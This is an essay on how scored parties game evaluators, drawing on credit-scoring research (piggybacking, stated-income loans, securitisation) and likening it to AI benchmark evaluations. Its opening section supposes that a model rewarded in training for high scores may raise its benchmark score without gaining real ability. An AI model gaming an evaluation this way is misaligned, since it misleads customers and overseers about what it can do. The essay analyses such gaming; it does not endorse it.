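# Gaming the Evaluator: What Credit Scoring Shows About AI Evaluations

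## How being scored changes what the score means

Credit scoring uses a borrower's records to calculate a number that predicts repayment, and lenders use that number to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Similarly, a tester gives an artificial intelligence (AI) model a set of tasks and reports how many it completes correctly, and customers and investors take the result as a sign of what the model can do. People who stand to gain from a high score usually know something about how it is calculated, and they act on that knowledge. Some of their actions make the borrower safer or the model more capable, but others raise the score and change little else. Once enough people take actions of the second kind, a given score no longer means what it did when the scoring method was designed.

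Suppose Ana applies for a loan. The lender is the *evaluator*, which sets the scoring rule and acts on the score. Ana is the *evaluated party*, who gains from a higher score. The lender wants to know whether she will repay, which is the *target*. Nobody can observe that on the day she applies, so the lender uses *features*, measured inputs such as her reported income and the share of her credit limit that she has used. Ana may also apply through a broker, who fills in the form and earns a commission if the lender approves the loan. The broker is an *intermediary*, a party between borrower and lender who supplies or selects the inputs.

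Now suppose a company submits its new model to a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that people use to compare AI models. The evaluator is the benchmark's designer, or a customer who decides what to buy based on the result. The feature is the model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions, and the target is its general ability, which a few hundred questions can only sample. The developer is the evaluated party. If training rewards the model for high scores, the model is an evaluated party too. In that case the developer also resembles Ana's broker, because the developer chooses which version and settings the evaluator sees.

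*Improvement* raises the score by raising the target. If Ana pays down her debts and keeps them down, her score rises because she has become a safer borrower. *Gaming* raises the score without a matching gain in the target, as when Ana moves a balance to an account the lender cannot see, or the developer trains the model on the benchmark's own questions. Telling the two apart in a real case requires a causal test, and many actions combine both. Most of the theory starts from the simplest case, in which changing the feature has no effect on the target.

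### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who raised it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had adopted targets for the money supply, and the statistical relationships behind those targets then broke down. In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have explained some decline, but that the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities the banks had chosen to target. His throwaway remark was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns regularities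 that are real but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, which distinguishes it from the familiar warning about spurious correlations. For example, borrowers who used little of their available credit may really have repaid more often when few of them knew that lenders considered this. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the idea to any system that people use a metric to improve, where they can push the metric so far that further gains on it are useless or harmful.

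The American economist Robert Lucas supplied a mechanism a year later. Forecasters estimated equations from past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas objected that these equations summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on the policy they face, so a new policy will change the equations. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the historical association between higher inflation and a busier economy. In his version, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for a rise in the price of their own product. Output above trend is then some constant k times the gap between actual and expected inflation. While firms expect 2 percent, a year of 5 percent inflation brings extra output of 3k, and a statistician looking back finds a dependable trade-off.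 If the government then aims for 5 percent every year, firms come to expect 5 percent and the extra output falls to zero. Lucas granted that the equations forecast well over short periods, but they fail when someone uses them to choose a policy, as a lender does when it estimates a default model from old loans and uses it to grant new ones.

### Scoring as a game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game with two moves. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting the other, Contestant. Contestant reads the rule and may change his features before Jury applies it, at a cost both players know. Jury wants its verdict on the changed features to match the truth about the original ones. Contestant's payoff is the value of being accepted minus the cost of the changes.

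*Strategic Classification* opens with the example of a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents could respond by filling an attic with cheap unread ones. The game counts acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. A family that already qualifies does nothing, and a family that falls short buys its way to the cutoff if that costs less than 2. Suppose the school requires 100 books and each book costs 0.04 on this scale. A family with 60 books spends 1.6 on the missing 40 and gets in, while a family with 40 books would have to spend 2.4 and gives up. The announced cutoff of 100 books is therefore, in effect, a cutoff of 51. The school could anticipate this and announce a higher number, which is the idea behind choosing a rule based on how people will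 respond to it.

The evaluator commits to a rule first and the evaluated party responds, which economists call a Stackelberg game. Hardt and colleagues note that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping credit scoring rules secret. They consider secrecy a weak defence, since details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts. Lenders in regulated markets also have less room for secrecy. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) quotes Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, on the requirement that lenders be able to trace and explain the effect of each variable on a score. Borrowers can use those explanations to work out what to change to raise their scores.

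Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" only for methods that break no rule. A forged payslip falls outside their definition, but it raises a score without making the borrower more likely to repay, so for the lender's purposes it is gaming too.

### How far a feature moves

In the school example, applicants are either accepted or rejected, so people either do enough to cross the line or do nothing. Many scores instead have graded consequences, where each extra point brings a slightly better interest rate or makes a slightly better impression on customers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) uses a model of this case that has a very compact solution.

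Call the level that a feature would have if nobody were scoring it the natural level, n. The evaluated party can move the feature to some other level, x. The evaluator multiplies the feature by a weight, b, to get the score. Moving the feature costs ½c(x − n)², where c is the *manipulation cost*: small moves are cheap and the price climbs steeply with distance. If we measure cost in the same units as points of score, the evaluated party chooses x to maximise

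b·x − ½c(x − n)²

Each further unit of the feature brings b points, however far the feature has already moved. Each further unit costs c(x − n), which grows with the distance from n. It pays to keep going until the cost of the next small step equals its reward, that is, until c(x − n) = b. The feature therefore moves by

x − n = b/c

and the score rises by b times that distance, or b²/c. The effort spent along the way comes to b²/(2c), half of the points gained.

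Suppose the feature has a weight of 2, and Ana, whose manipulation cost is 1, competes with Ben, whose cost is 10. Ana moves her feature by 2 units and gains 4 points. Ben moves his by 0.2 units and gains 0.4 points. Ana gains 3.6 points more than Ben for reasons unrelated to repayment. Since each unit of the feature is worth 2 points, she ties with Ben if his natural feature is 1.8 units higher than hers.

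| Weight b | Manipulation cost c | Feature moves by | Score rises by | Effort spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (Ana) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 (Ben) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 (Ana) | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 (Ben) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

In the lower half of the table, the weight is doubled, which quadruples everyone's gain in points. Ana's score is now 14.4 points too high relative to Ben's, and at 4 points per unit she can tie with him when his natural feature is 3.6 units higher. An evaluator who finds a feature informative will want to give it more weight, but the natural difference between Ana and Ben that the score can hide grows in direct proportion to that weight.

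In Björkegren and colleagues' model, how hard it is to change a feature depends on both the feature and the person. Some behaviours are easier to change than others, and some people have more technical skill or more free time to spend on changing them. Developers differ in similar ways when they try to raise a benchmark score. One with a large team and a good guess at the question format can raise accuracy easily, while a small laboratory with an equally good model may not have anyone to spare for the job.

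The formula also assumes that a point is worth the same to everybody, which is not quite true in lending. Gamba and Hennesy model a lender who sets each interest rate so that the expected return on the loan equals the risk-free rate. A given rise in the assessed chance of repayment then cuts the rate more for a weak borrower than for a strong one. If the risk-free rate is 5 percent and the lender recovers 40 percent of the loan after a default, a borrower who raises her assessed chance of repayment from 80 to 85 percent saves 4.8 percentage points of interest, while one who raises it from 94 to 99 percent saves 3.5. In the standard statistical models that lenders use for default (logit and probit), borrowers therefore manipulate more the worse their true position is, even when manipulation is no cheaper for them.

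### When gaming leaves the ranking intact, and when it does not

If everyone has Ana's cost of 1, a weight of 2 raises every score by 4 points. The applicants' ranking and the gaps between their scores stay the same, so a lender who knows about the increase can subtract 4 from each score and use the scores as before.

Nearly the same thing can happen in a credit market even when costs differ. In one version of Gamba and Hennesy's model, each borrower either raises the feature by a fixed amount at a private cost or leaves it alone. If the feature predicts repayment strongly enough, the saving in interest exceeds even the highest cost in the population, so every borrower manipulates. The lender can then keep the old weight on the feature, lower all scores by a constant, and predict default as well as if manipulation were impossible. Re-estimating the model once on the new borrowers is enough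 to find this correction. The ranking survives because everyone moves by the same amount, which equal costs also ensure under the linear score.

Uniform gaming still does some damage. Björkegren and colleagues point out that people can spend a great deal on manipulation that leaves the predictions unharmed. In the example above, each applicant puts in effort worth 2 points and ends up where she started relative to the others, but an applicant who stopped alone would fall 4 points behind. Uniform gaming can also mislead people who read a score as a level rather than a rank. A lender that keeps the old pass mark without subtracting the 4 points approves people it would once have refused. Similarly, if two developers have both gained ten points on a benchmark by the same trick, a customer can still tell which model is stronger, but may lose quite a lot by believing that a score of 90 percent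 means a model can do a certain job unsupervised.

Gaming is harder to correct for when it moves people by different amounts. If the lender knew everyone's manipulation cost, it could subtract 4 points from Ana and 0.4 from Ben. In practice it sees only the reported feature, so it cannot tell whether a high value comes from a high natural level or a low manipulation cost. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this situation in *Muddled Information*, where people differ in both their natural action and their "gaming ability", roughly the inverse of manipulation cost. They find that as the incentive to score high grows, the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. On this account, a credit score with very high stakes would gradually become a measure of skill at managing credit scores.

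The size of the loss is easy to work out in a simpler model that Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, built afterwards. Its response rule is in essence the formula above: the observed feature equals the natural level plus the weight times gaming ability. If natural levels and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the share of the variation in the observed feature that still comes from natural differences is

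variance of n / (variance of n + b² × variance of gaming ability)

With both variances equal to 1, the share is 100 percent when the evaluator ignores the feature, 50 percent at a weight of 1, 20 percent at a weight of 2 and 10 percent at a weight of 3. If gaming ability did not vary, as in the equal-cost case, the second term in the denominator would be zero and the share would stay at 100 percent whatever the weight.

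The same arithmetic leads to Goodhart's law. Suppose a lender estimates the weight from past borrowers, who had no reason to manipulate the feature, and gets exactly 1. After it publishes the rule and new borrowers respond, it estimates the weight again from their data and gets 0.5. Gamba and Hennesy prove a version of this for default models: once a lender starts using weights estimated from clean data, re-estimating the model gives a lower intercept, a lower weight on the feature, or both. The one exception is a feature that never predicted default, where the estimates don't change because borrowers have no reason to manipulate it. Gamba and Hennesy also quote Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, as concerned that scores may no longer mean what they used to because people work so hard to raise them.

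The stakes of a score depend on everyone who uses it, not only the evaluator who designed it. *Muddled Information* shows that revealing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If landlords and insurers begin to consult credit scores, borrowers gain more from each point, so they manipulate their scores more, and the scores become less useful to the lenders who used them first. A benchmark that researchers built for their own comparisons would presumably become less useful to them in the same way once investors started to quote it.

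*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that where a score sets a price, such as the terms of a loan, making the score partly harder to game can increase gaming. An evaluator might do this by verifying part of what applicants report. Gaming increases when most of the variation in the score was gameable to start with, because the market's trust in the score then grows faster than the opportunities for gaming shrink. In rough terms of the formula, verification raises c, but it also persuades lenders to raise b. If c doubles and b triples, everyone moves the feature 1.5 times as far as before. Where evaluators instead award a fixed number of places by rank, Gans and Kominers find that making the score harder to game always reduces average gaming. A contest for the top position on a public ranking of AI models looks more like the rank case.

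### When manipulation helps the evaluator

So far, the difficulty of manipulating a score has been either unrelated to what the score is meant to measure or a nuisance. The American economist Michael Spence described the opposite case in a 1973 model of the job market, in which workers know how productive they are but employers do not. *Signaling to Experts*, a later paper on hiring, starts from a version of the model in which education teaches nothing useful but is harder for less productive workers to complete.

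A small example shows why this is enough. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. A year of extra schooling costs a productive worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. The employer offers a wage of 2 to people with a year and a half of extra schooling and a wage of 1 to everyone else. Productive workers enrol, because the schooling costs them 0.75 and raises their wage by 1. The others don't, because it would cost them 1.5 for the same raise. The schooling sorts the two groups perfectly, even though it makes nobody better at the job. More generally, Frankel and Kartik state that if better types can always raise the feature at a lower cost, the evaluator can match each person's reward exactly to her type.

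Suppose Ana and Ben have identical natural features, but Ana will repay and Ben will not. Before the lender publishes its rule, it cannot use the feature to choose between them. Afterwards Ana, whose manipulation cost is 1, is 3.6 points above Ben, and the lender chooses correctly because she manipulated. Björkegren and colleagues find in a simulation that when ease of manipulation correlates with the outcome being predicted, manipulation improves the predictions even of a scoring rule that doesn't account for it. If Ben has the low cost instead, the lender lends to the wrong person because of the same 3.6-point gap.

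This is consistent with the muddling result because the evaluator wants to know different things in the two models. In the simple muddling model, the target is the natural level itself, so manipulation can only obscure it. In the example where everyone has the same natural feature, that feature contains no information about the target, and all the information comes from who can change it easily. Manipulation can help only if how easily people can manipulate the feature carries information about the target that the natural feature lacks.

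Whether the people who game a score most are also the ones who merit a high score varies by setting, and theory cannot settle it. Frankel and Kartik suggest that pupils with good schooling also tend to have good support for test preparation, while online sellers who pay for fake reviews probably cut corners on their products as well. Either pattern could hold in credit. An organised person finds it easy to keep her balances low and is also likely to repay on time. But the borrower with the strongest motive to inflate her income is often the one who cannot afford the loan, and Gamba and Hennesy's pricing result points in that direction.

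Even when signalling sorts people correctly, it uses up part of the benefit. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates the wasted share, which is what a person spends on signalling divided by what she would gain if she could prove her type for free. For a standard family of cost and reward functions, this share is β/(β + σ). Here β is the percentage by which the reward rises when others think a person's type is 1 percent higher, and σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when her type really is 1 percent higher. In the textbook case both equal 1, so signalling uses up half of the gain.

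In that formula, making the signal harder for everyone to produce does not change the wasted share, because people produce less of the signal and spend the same in total. Scaling down the rewards does not change the share either, because spending and gains shrink in proportion. More competition does raise the share. In a contest with a single prize, and under simple assumptions about how ability varies, N contestants waste a share of (N − 1)/N, which is half with two contestants and 90 percent with ten. These figures count only the signallers' private gains. In a labour market where firms invest in the workers they hire, Frankel and Kartik find that accurate sorting can be worth its cost if workers differ enough in ability or the better ones have a large enough cost advantage.

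## How borrowers raise a score without becoming safer

Lenders eventually learn who repays, so loan records can partly show whether people who game a score are better or worse risks than their scores indicate. The answer depends on what the borrower changed and which change the scoring rule rewarded. Borrowers can change their credit bureau record, the facts they report on an application, or the everyday behaviour that some lenders now measure.

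### Renting someone else's credit history

In the United States, a credit card holder can add another person to the account as an authorised user, who may spend on it but does not owe the debt. The account's whole history then appears in that person's credit record. If Ana's aunt has paid her card on time for fifteen years and adds Ana this month, Ana's record gains fifteen years of on-time payments.

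*Piggybacking*, in which people with poor credit histories buy places as authorised users on strangers' cards, grew out of a measure against discrimination. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) traces it to complaints in the 1970s from women who could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts in the husband's name alone. Since 1975 a Federal Reserve rule, Regulation B, has required lenders to report a spouse who is an authorised user and to consider the shared account when that spouse applies for credit. Lenders generally report all authorised users without noting which ones are spouses, so people who build scoring models cannot tell spouses from strangers. Companies began selling places on strangers' cards in 2007. The buyer receives neither the card nor the account number, and the cardholder takes part of the fee.

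Avery and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated how much a buyer could gain. They used 232,467 credit records from June 2003 and a scoring model that the Board's staff had built to imitate commercial ones. The model places each person on a percentile scale from 0 to 100. They added one fictitious card to every record and recalculated the scores. The card was opened in 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments.

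The average score rose by 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from an average of 37.9. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest group, moved up to near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers became prime. A history of missed payments was much harder to hide. Among subprime borrowers who had been delinquent at least twice in the previous two years, just 7.9 percent reached near-prime. These figures are roughly an upper bound, since the fictitious card was older and had a higher limit than about 90 percent of real ones. A rented account can also lower the buyer's score if the cardholder later stops paying.

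Score makers could stop this gaming by ignoring authorised-user accounts, as VantageScore, a competitor of the FICO score, already did. Avery and colleagues re-estimated their model without these accounts, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how well a score separates good payers from bad ones, fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The drop was generally larger for people with few accounts or short histories, because the model had little else to go on. These people also gain the most from renting an account.

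The 2003 records also predate the piggybacking companies by four years. Most authorised users in them presumably had a real connection to the cardholder, and shared finances would explain why the accounts helped to predict repayment. Once strangers could pay to be added to an account, a lender using the old weights was relying on a correlation measured before those sales began.

American Banker's *Crackdown on Piggybacking Creates Unintentional Woes* reports that major lenders complained to Fair Isaac about credit-repair firms that were inflating applicants' scores. In June 2007 the company announced that its next model, FICO 08, would leave out authorised-user accounts (The Credit Scoring Site's *A bleak account* quotes the press release), but it restored them the following year. FICO's *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts* describes a patent-pending method for reducing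 the effect of tampering, without giving details. It estimates that more than 50 million Americans are legitimate authorised users, and notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law behind Regulation B, requires lenders to consider accounts that both spouses may use. A former Fair Isaac manager told American Banker that the card issuers were at fault, since they could have asked authorised users how they were related to the cardholder.

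US regulators were slower. Avery and colleagues noted in 2010 that the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, had taken no action against the sellers. In 2020 it settled with one of them, BoostMyScore, which had promised to add 100 to 120 points to buyers' scores within six weeks. The law firm Orrick (2020) reports that the company charged between $325 and $4,000 per account, and that the FTC disputed both its promises and its claim that piggybacking was legal. In the FTC's view, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not protect the practice. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Credit Repair Company Settles FTC Charges That It Deceived Consumers* (2020) puts the company's revenue since 2015 at more than $6.6 million. It also reports that the FTC stated in its complaint that most mortgage underwriters disregard piggybacked accounts, so some customers may have paid for a higher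 score that their mortgage lender ignored.

In a later settlement, the FTC barred another firm from marketing authorised-user status unless the customer gets actual access to the account. Rhode quotes a complaint about the sale of a database of 220 willing cardholders with 524 accounts in *FTC Shuts Down Credit Repair Using Tradelines, Piggybacking, and Identity Theft Reports*. The database sold for $152,500, or about $290 per account. The sale gives a market price for manipulation, whose cost is usually hard to observe.

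### Incomes that nobody checked

During the US housing boom of the 2000s, many lenders offered low-documentation mortgages, which let applicants state their income without proving it. People in the industry called them liar's loans. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, studied all 721,767 loans that one large bank made between January 2004 and February 2008, of which 70 percent had low documentation. Among borrowers who had documented their income, higher earners were less likely to fall seriously behind on their payments. Among low-documentation borrowers, those who reported higher incomes were more likely to fall behind, and this pattern was strongest for loans that came through independent brokers.

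The obvious explanation was that high stated incomes were often exaggerated, but the bank had no record of what these borrowers really earned, so Jiang and colleagues estimated it. Using borrowers with documented incomes, they worked out how income varied with credit score, age, sex, ethnicity, neighbourhood conditions and year. They applied the results to the low-documentation borrowers and treated any stated income above the prediction as a proxy for exaggeration. If people like Ben typically document $6,000 a month and Ben states $7,500, his excess is $1,500, or 25 percent. The average excess in the data was 28.7 percent and the median was 20 percent.

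This method assumes that low-documentation borrowers do not earn more than documented borrowers with the same characteristics. Jiang and colleagues argue that people with high incomes had a reason to prove them, because they could get better terms. They left out the self-employed, who often choose low documentation because their income is hard to certify. The assumption seems reasonable for averages, but the estimate for any individual is very rough because the equation explains only 6.9 percent of the variation in documented incomes.

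Among broker loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the excess was associated with a 1.4 percentage point higher chance of delinquency, with loan terms held constant. The figure was 4.0 points when the estimate included the effect of the terms, mainly the larger loans that borrowers could get by stating a higher income. That is about half the gap in delinquency between low-documentation and documented broker loans. Brokers earned commission on volume and may have encouraged the exaggeration.

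Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on documented loans, where an income above the prediction had to be real. For these borrowers, the same increase went with a 0.51 point lower chance of delinquency, whereas for borrowers who only stated their income it went with a higher chance. This contrast is probably the study's best evidence that a good deal of the excess in stated incomes came from lying.

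Commenting on an earlier draft, Bocian and Ernst argued that the analysis should control for changes in house prices in each metropolitan area, because falling prices drive defaults. The objection has some merit, since low-documentation loans were especially popular where prices had been rising quickly. If prices later fell hardest in those places, the crash could explain some of the defaults that seem to result from lying. The comparison with documented loans partly addresses this, because those borrowers also went through the crash, though not necessarily in the same places.

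National Mortgage News' *MARI Stated Income Loans Invite Fraud* reports that one lender compared 100 of its stated-income loans with tax records. Borrowers had overstated their income by at least 5 percent on 90 percent of the loans, and by more than half on almost 60 percent. Jiang and colleagues found a much smaller median exaggeration of 20 percent, though they regard that estimate as conservative. But the lender's sample was small, the lender was anonymous, and tax records can understate what self-employed people earn.

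Some borrowers lied about where they would live, because lenders charge lower rates on a borrower's own home than on an investment property. Elul, Payne and Tilson find that investors who falsely claimed to be owner-occupiers performed substantially worse than similar borrowers who were telling the truth about living in the home. They also performed worse than investors who disclosed that they were investors, so being an investor does not alone explain their extra risk. By the end of 2008, their loans made up nearly one-sixth of the loans in default.

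### Clusters around a cutoff

Misreporting can also show up in the distribution of reported numbers. Suppose applicants believe $50,000 in savings will impress a lender. True savings should vary smoothly around that figure, with about as many people slightly below it as slightly above. If many more applicants report $51,000 than $49,000, some of them have probably overstated their savings to get above $50,000.

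*Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) found that significantly more US mortgage borrowers reported assets just above round numbers than just below them. Borrowers just above a round number were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, in a sample with an average delinquency rate of 20 percent. Where nobody had verified the assets, the difference exceeded 40 points. Misreporting was most common in areas with low financial literacy or low social capital.

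These effects are much larger than the 4 points in Jiang and colleagues' study, but the two measures are not comparable. The study's measure of excess income mixes exaggeration with ordinary differences between people who look alike on paper, which weakens its link to delinquency. Borrowers clustered just past a threshold are a narrower group, and a higher share of them adjusted their answer.

Garmaise added threshold effects to a risk model and found that it caught more future delinquencies, though it also misclassified some safe loans. A lender would have to be careful about using such a signal elsewhere. *The Luxury of Rounding* (Hu and Kraft, 2026), for example, found that borrowers on an online lending platform who requested non-round amounts repaid worse. Hu and Kraft's explanation is that people under tighter financial constraints have more reason to work out exactly how much they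 need. The platform's interest rates did not reflect this information. If they had, borrowers who found out could easily have rounded their requests.

In the mortgage studies, the people who misreported were worse risks, but a rule that rewards looking poor can lead better risks to misreport. Mikhed, Raina and colleagues (2023) examined a policy that made insolvent debtors repay more of their debt if their income exceeded a cutoff. Some debtors responded by reporting an income just below it. They were less likely than others to default on their repayment plans, as one would expect if they were hiding income. Their creditors still lost money because the plans asked for too little. Mikhed and colleagues estimate the loss at 12 to 36 percent of the total payout per filing. An evaluator who looked only at default rates would have missed this loss and rated these debtors as good customers.

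### Phones as credit records

Many people in Kenya have no useful file at a credit bureau, so digital lenders use data from their phones instead. With the borrower's permission, an app can read the text messages that confirm each mobile payment and work out what the person earns and spends. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on nine months of fieldwork in 2025 among the people in Nairobi who build credit-scoring models from such data, including interviews with 30 participants.

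A developer at one startup recalled that its first model relied on how much money had moved through an applicant's accounts, and that only about 20 percent of the loans were repaid. The people with the most cash flow often had loans from five or six lenders and did not much mind small late penalties. Cash flow was a poor guide to repayment even without gaming. A lender that does not check whether borrowers changed their behaviour could easily mistake this kind of failure for manipulation.

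A data scientist at a large bank described the risk that customers who realised that frequent transactions raised their credit limit could move money around just to raise it. In response, the bank capped how far such activity could raise a limit. Its final score also gives 85 percent of the weight to credit bureau data and only 15 percent to the bank's internal score. The low weight discourages manipulation, but the bank also loses some of whatever the transactions reveal about honest customers.

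Other defences catch people who are not gaming anything. The startup treats a device as suspicious if it has sent 20 loan applications in ten days under four phone numbers. Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that sharing a phone is common among rural people and low-income people in cities, the customers these lenders say they want to include. Phone numbers are also unreliable as identities. Some borrowers change SIM cards to escape a debt, and phone companies reissue inactive numbers, so a new owner can inherit a stranger's default.

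These accounts all come from practitioners describing what they had seen or feared, and none of them measured how many borrowers game the models. Björkegren and colleagues come closer to an estimate. They ran a field experiment in Kenya to study how people change their phone use when they benefit from it.

Whoever chooses which payments to report can also skew a credit score. FindKnowDo's *Congressional Democrats Ask FICO to Rethink BNPL Credit Scoring* describes a letter from late 2025 about "buy now, pay later" loans, which split a purchase into instalments. In it, members of the US Congress objected that some providers report missed payments but leave out the ones made on time. They wanted these loans to count only if providers report good and bad payments consistently. Such selective reporting makes borrowers look riskier than they are. If borrowers chose which payments to add to their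 own files, the bias would presumably run the other way, since few people would volunteer a missed bill.

### What verification changed, and what remains hidden

Lenders can gain from checking what borrowers report. Garmaise's misreporting effect was largest where nobody had verified the assets. In Jiang and colleagues' data, documented income predicted repayment in the normal way. Low documentation also let applicants leave the income question blank. Only 0.8 percent of documented loans had no income on file, compared with 9.4 percent of low-documentation loans. Among low-documentation loans from brokers, those with no income on file were 6 percentage points more likely to become delinquent.

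Verifying incomes alone would not have closed the whole gap in delinquency between low-documentation and full-documentation loans. The gap ranged from about 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on who had arranged the loan, and the characteristics the bank could see explained almost none of it. Jiang and colleagues attribute perhaps half of the gap to false incomes. The rest may come from things a payslip would not have shown, such as other large expenses. Applicants also chose whether to prove their income, and those with something to hide had more reason not to. The bank charged only 0.24 percentage points more interest on fixed-rate loans with low documentation, although low documentation was associated with a 9.4 percentage point higher chance of delinquency among otherwise similar loans.

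After the crisis, as Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida note, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted an "Ability to Repay" rule that requires lenders to document borrowers' incomes more thoroughly. The rule makes it harder to report a false income, but it doesn't stop borrowers from renting a credit card history. Each input needs its own check, because borrowers can turn to whichever one is still easy to change.

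Nobody knows how common most of these practices are. Avery and colleagues did not try to count piggybackers, because credit bureau data make them difficult or impossible to identify. Surveys are not much help either. *Lying about Borrowing* (2007) found that 40 percent of men under-reported their borrowing to interviewers. Clusters around a cutoff reveal only the people who aimed for it, so they miss an applicant who overstates her income by 15 percent but does not end up near a cutoff.

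The cases researchers find are probably not typical. Regulators pursue sellers who advertise, and the mortgage studies identify harmful misreporting largely by the defaults that follow. A borrower who overstated her income and then repaid looks like any other good customer. Even the bank in *Liar's Loan?* had little evidence of misreporting for most of the boom, because its low-documentation loans were not delinquent considerably more often than its other loans until 2007.

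## How lenders and brokers exploit what the model cannot see

A broker who earns commission on Ana's loan loses nothing if she later defaults. During the US housing boom, many mortgage lenders were in nearly the same position, because they sold most of their loans soon after making them. In *securitisation*, a lender sells its mortgages to a bank that pools thousands of them and issues securities, which pay investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. The lender gets its money back at once and can lend it again, while the investors take over the risk of default. The bank usually divides the pool into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the riskiest tranche first and reach the safest, rated AAA, only if they are very large.

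The practice spread quickly in the subprime market. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) report in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* that US subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005. The share that lenders securitised rose from less than 30 percent in 1995 to over 80 percent in 2006.

The investors were evaluators who never met a borrower. They saw *hard information*, which a third party can verify, such as the credit score, the interest rate and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). The lender might also know that Ben's employer was planning layoffs, or that the appraiser had valued his house too highly. This is *soft information*, known only to people who dealt with the applicant. The lender could not prove it to the investors buying its loans, so it could not charge them more for loans it knew to be good.

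### Why a lender that sells its loans stops checking

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, model a lender that sees the hard information for free and can pay to learn more before making or refusing a loan. Investors then buy a fixed share of the lender's loans, picking them at random, but cannot tell whether it paid for the extra information.

As a simplified example, suppose every applicant with a certain credit score wants $100,000 and would owe $120,000 with interest, and that a lender recovers nothing after a default. Four in five applicants are safe and have a 95 percent chance of repaying, so a loan to one of them is worth $114,000 on average. The rest are risky and have a 70 percent chance, so a loan to one of them is worth $84,000. For $200 per applicant, the lender can find out who is risky and refuse them. Its average profit per applicant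 is then as follows.

| | Checks and refuses risky applicants | Lends to everyone unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every loan | $11,000 | $8,000 |
| Sells every loan to investors who trust it to check | $11,000 | $14,000 |
| Sells every loan to investors who expect no checks | $6,200 | $8,000 |

A lender that keeps its loans will check its applicants. If it sells the loans to investors who trust it to check and pay $114,000 per loan, it earns more by skipping the check and selling the risky loans at the same price. But investors foresee this and pay only $108,000, the average value of a loan to an unchecked applicant. At that price, checking would cost the lender $200 per applicant and reduce its sales by a fifth, so it lends to everyone. It earns $3,000 less per applicant than if it could prove it had checked.

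A lender that sells only some of its loans still bears part of the risk. With these numbers, it checks every applicant if it sells up to half of its loans, and checks none if it sells more than 62.5 percent. Rajan and colleagues prove that two such thresholds exist in their fuller model, where the lender also uses soft information to offer safer borrowers a lower rate. They add that a lender who could choose which loans to sell would keep the ones it judged best from its soft information and sell the others.

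### Interest rates and defaults from 1997 to 2006

Rajan and colleagues tested the theory on securitised subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. They treat 1997–2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans, as a period of low securitisation, and the years from 2001, when lenders sold about 70 percent, as a period of high securitisation. As securitisation grew, lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the variables investors saw, even when other variables pointed to a worse borrower. The numbers below come from the 2009 draft. The published article of the same title (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) reaches the same broad conclusions but puts more stress on lenders' motives.

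If lenders use soft information, two borrowers with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio will often pay different interest rates. Rajan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in rates these two variables explained each year. The share rose from about 3 percent in 1997 to almost 50 percent in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also narrowed, by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores below 600 and 0.05 points for higher ones. Standard contracts became more common over this period, which could also have narrowed the spread, but the pattern remained after Rajan and colleagues controlled for other contract terms. The published article adds that interest rates became worse at predicting default, as one would expect if lenders had stopped using private knowledge to set them.

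When lenders stop checking, a default model fitted on earlier loans underpredicts defaults even if every input is accurate, which is the Lucas critique applied to lenders. In the example above, 5 percent of borrowers default while the lender checks and 10 percent default once it stops, although their credit scores have not changed.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan, level of documentation and any penalty for early repayment. They then used the model, without refitting it, to predict which later loans would default within two years. For loans made in 2004, it predicted a default rate of about 6 percent, but the actual rate was 13.9 percent. The gap grew to 14.7 percentage points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans.

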